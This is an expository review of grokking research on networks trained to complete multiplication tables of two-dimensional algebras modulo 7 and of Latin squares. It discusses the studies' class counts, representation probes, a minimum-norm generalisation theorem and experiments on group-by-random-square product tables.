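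Apart from the row and column for zero, the multiplication table of the complex numbers modulo 7 is the table for addition modulo 48 with the elements renamed. Because −1 has no square root modulo 7, every nonzero element has an inverse, and the 48 nonzero elements form a cyclic group.

Groups fit into this framework through an algebra with one basis vector per group element. Entry (i, j, k) of its structure tensor is 1 if the product of elements i and j is element k, and 0 otherwise, so the tensor is the same array as the word tensor of ab. Notsawo and colleagues describe training on a group as equivalent to training on this algebra. But the group's table contains only the products of basis vectors, and for S_3 modulo 7 the basis vectors are just six of the algebra's 117,649 elements. Their experiments use complete algebras, so the results don't automatically apply to groups.

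### The effect of each property

Notsawo and colleagues sorted all two-dimensional algebras modulo 7 by their properties.

| Associative | Commutative | Has an identity | Published count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 996 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 1,741 |
| Yes | No | No | 96 |
| No | Yes | No | 114,912 |
| No | No | No | 5,647,056 |

They drew ten algebras from each class and trained networks on 20% to 90% of each algebra's table, with two runs per setting. The networks only memorised when trained on little data, but generalised after a delay when trained on more. This delay shrank as the training fraction grew.

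The networks learned fastest on the associative and commutative algebras without an identity, followed by the associative but non-commutative ones. The other three classes were almost indistinguishable. Notsawo and colleagues conclude that associativity helps most when there is no identity. They reason that an identity adds a constraint on the matrices that can represent an algebra, which leaves the network fewer solutions to find.

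The published counts cast doubt on this conclusion. Defining a two-dimensional algebra with an identity requires choosing which of the 48 nonzero vectors is the identity and which of the 49 vectors is the square of one further basis vector. There are therefore 48 × 49 = 2,352 algebras with an identity, not the published 996. The combined count for associative and commutative algebras, 2,737, is correct, so 1,356 of the 1,741 algebras listed without an identity must have one. If the researchers sampled from these lists, about eight of the ten algebras in their fastest class had an identity.

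The other 385 of the 1,741 algebras do lack an identity, and their multiplication tables are unusually simple. The product depends on only one number modulo 7 from each factor, so the full table is a 7 × 7 table with each cell repeated 49 times.

In each of the 96 non-commutative algebras, the product uv is either f(u)·v or f(v)·u, where f is a linear function that maps a vector to a number modulo 7. In the case f(u)·v, the 49 rows of the table form seven sets of seven identical rows. Even with a training fraction of 20%, there is a 74% chance that at least one of a held-out cell's six copies is in the training set. The networks trained on these tables may have been fast because the tables repeat rather than because the product is associative.

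Among the slower classes, algebras that were associative, commutative and had an identity were no easier to learn than algebras with none of these properties. Commutativity also made no visible difference to the non-associative algebras. With ten algebras per class, small effects could have gone unnoticed, but the networks did not need any of the three properties to generalise.

Every algebra with an identity in this experiment was also associative and commutative, as all two-dimensional algebras with an identity are. A non-commutative associative algebra with an identity needs at least three dimensions. Notsawo and colleagues added two such algebras, the 2 × 2 matrices modulo 3 and the upper triangular 2 × 2 matrices modulo 5, and again found delayed generalisation.

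They also compared tensors by rank, meaning the rank of the matrix formed by flattening the structure tensor. Networks generalised sooner when the rank was low, which fits the explanation based on repeated cells. The paper reports that sparse tensors, those with many zeros, were also easier to learn. But sparsity depends on the basis, and changing the basis only relabels the 49 vectors, which makes no difference to the network. If sparse tensors are easier, it must be because they tend to define simpler algebras.

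### Whether the networks learn the algebra's representation

Algebras, like groups, can have matrix representations, and Notsawo and colleagues looked for a related structure in networks trained on the complex numbers modulo 7. They fitted a bilinear map, which is linear in each input, to predict the network's feature vector for the correct answer uv from its feature vectors for u and v. They scored the fit by the average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual vectors.

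The score stayed fairly low while the network memorised and rose sharply when it generalised. When data was scarce, higher scores went with higher test accuracy across layers and training fractions. The exception was the transformer's embedding layer, whose score hardly changed as test accuracy rose. Notsawo and colleagues suspect this is because the embedding and output layers shared weights.

The experiment shows a correlation but does not identify a circuit. The researchers fitted the bilinear map freely instead of taking it from the algebra's structure tensor, so a high score shows only that some bilinear map relates the features, not that the features are matrices that multiply as the algebra requires. They also did not intervene on the features to test whether the network depends on them. Apart from zero, the algebra they chose is addition with the elements relabelled, so even a complete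 circuit for it would reveal little about operations that are not groups.

A network could not use the representation circuit to generalise on most of these algebras. Matrix multiplication is associative, so matrices can represent an algebra with a different matrix for each element only if the algebra is associative. More than 99.9% of the 5.8 million tensors are not. A network that generalises on a non-associative one must use another method, perhaps one that exploits the linearity of the product, but Notsawo and colleagues don't identify it.

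### Latin squares

A Latin square is a q × q table of q symbols in which every symbol appears exactly once in each row and column. Every group table is a Latin square, but most Latin squares are not group tables, even after relabelling. In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked which Latin squares a network can complete from a random part of the table.

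An experiment with q = 97 compared ten random relabellings of modular addition with Latin squares built from random matchings, which give each symbol a random set of cells with one in each row and column. Both kinds of table were written as polynomials modulo 97. One relabelled addition table had 9,118 terms and a total degree of 190. The random-matching tables had the same degree and almost the same share of nonzero terms, so the polynomials did not reveal which tables were relabelled addition.

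In all 30 runs on relabelled addition, the network memorised and then generalised, with a median test accuracy of 100%. In the 24 runs on random-matching tables, the network fitted its training cells but ended with a test accuracy below 0.14%, whereas guessing gives about 1%.

Accuracy can fall below chance because a symbol already seen in a held-out cell's row or column is always wrong for that cell, and a network that tends to predict such symbols does worse than random guessing. Even perfect use of the Latin rule, that each symbol appears once per row and column, would help little, because with 30% of the cells visible it excludes only about half of the symbols for a typical cell. This raises the chance of a correct guess to about 2%.

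### What the theorem covers

Many networks can fit the same training cells and disagree about the rest, so one successful run does not show that success was inevitable. Gu and colleagues therefore study all the networks that weight decay might ideally lead to. Among the networks that give the right answer a lead of at least 1 on every training cell, these are the ones with the smallest sum of squared weights, the minimum-norm networks. For a chosen accuracy threshold, a set of training cells is

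- all-good if every minimum-norm network reaches the threshold on the held-out cells
- no-good if none does
- mixed if some do and others don't.

Relabelling a table does not change its classification, because it only reorders the weights. The networks in the theorem have a separate embedding for each input and one layer of q² ReLU neurons. Let α be the share of cells used for training and τ the accuracy threshold, both fixed and strictly between 0 and 1. As q grows, the theorem makes two statements:

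1. For addition modulo q, the accuracy of the worst minimum-norm network on the held-out cells converges to 1 in probability. The table is therefore all-good with a probability that approaches 1.
2. For a Latin square drawn uniformly at random, take any learner that sees only the training cells. The probability that it reaches accuracy τ on the held-out cells is at most (2e²)^N · q^(−τ(1−α)N), where N = q², and this approaches 0. The probability that the square is all-good therefore also approaches 0.

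A corollary extends the first statement to every sequence of finite commutative groups of growing order, in any relabelling.

The proof for addition starts from the Fourier circuit, which can compute the whole table with small weights using roughly log q frequencies. A minimum-norm network can't have larger weights than this, because the Fourier circuit also fits the training cells. Gu and colleagues then show that, for almost every choice of training cells, no network with such small weights can fit those cells and still get a fixed share of the others wrong. The minimum-norm networks therefore give the right answers, but the proof doesn't show that they contain the Fourier circuit. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, and real training may stop before it reaches a minimum-norm network.

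Latin squares are almost never all-good, but the second statement leaves open whether they are usually mixed or no-good, and nobody has proved either. Some minimum-norm network might happen to predict the held-out cells correctly, even though no learner could pick it out from the training cells alone. No one knows of a family of Latin squares that stays mixed as q grows.

At finite sizes, the bound is weaker than the limit suggests. For q = 97 and a training fraction of 30%, it is informative only for accuracies above about 84%. The runs on random-matching tables had accuracies far below that, but these tables are not uniformly random Latin squares, so the runs don't test the theorem directly.

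Non-commutative groups are also an open case. Gu and colleagues conjecture that a family of Latin squares can be all-good only if a network with small weights can compute nearly the whole table, as the Fourier circuit does for addition.

### Missing rules and missed rules

The second part of the theorem follows from a counting argument, so it holds for any learner. There are at least 10^1,972 Latin squares of order 49. A learner that sees 30% of the cells sees 720 of them, and those cells can be filled in at most 10^1,217 ways. On average, at least 10^755 squares are therefore consistent with what the learner has seen. A learner fails on a random Latin square because it has too little information, so a different circuit would not help.

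The two-dimensional algebras modulo 7 have tables of the same size, but there are only 5.8 million of them, because eight numbers modulo 7 determine the entire table. This holds even if the product is neither associative nor commutative. If a network failed on one of these tables despite having plenty of data, the reason would be that it lacked a mechanism for computing the rule, since the table does have one.

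Gu and colleagues also trained networks on tables that mix a group with a random Latin square. They used tables of order 64, trained on about 30% of the cells, and did six runs per table. C_2^6 is the group of six-bit strings under bitwise addition modulo 2. The elements of C_8 × R_8 are pairs. Their first parts combine by addition modulo 8, and their second parts by a random 8 × 8 Latin square.

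| Table | Median test accuracy | Runs at 99% or above |
|---|---|---|
| C_2^6 | 100% | 6 of 6 |
| C_64 | 94.9% | 3 of 6 |
| C_8 × C_8 | 94.1% | 2 of 6 |
| Dihedral group with 64 elements | 87.0% | 1 of 6 |
| C_8 × R_8 | 23.1% | 1 of 6 |

The low accuracy on C_8 × R_8 has a different cause from the failures on fully random tables. Its random part has only 64 entries, and each appears in 64 cells of the full table, so the training cells almost certainly reveal all of them. A learner that recognized each element as a pair could therefore complete the whole table. One of the six networks nearly did, but the other five did not learn this rule.

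On C_2 × R_32, the networks got the C_2 part of the answer right more than 98% of the time, but their accuracy on the full answer was at chance or below. Here too, the training cells contain more information than the networks used. Each entry of R_32 appears in four cells, so for about two-thirds of the held-out cells, the training set includes at least one of the other three cells with the same entry.

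More training data can close such a gap. On C_2³ × R_8, the median accuracy for the full answer was 1.7% at a training fraction of 20%, 88.2% at 30% and 98.5% at 40%. At 30%, the networks did far better than on C_8 × R_8, whose random part is the same size. The group part may explain the difference, since the irreps of C_2³ take only the values ±1, which ReLU neurons can multiply exactly.
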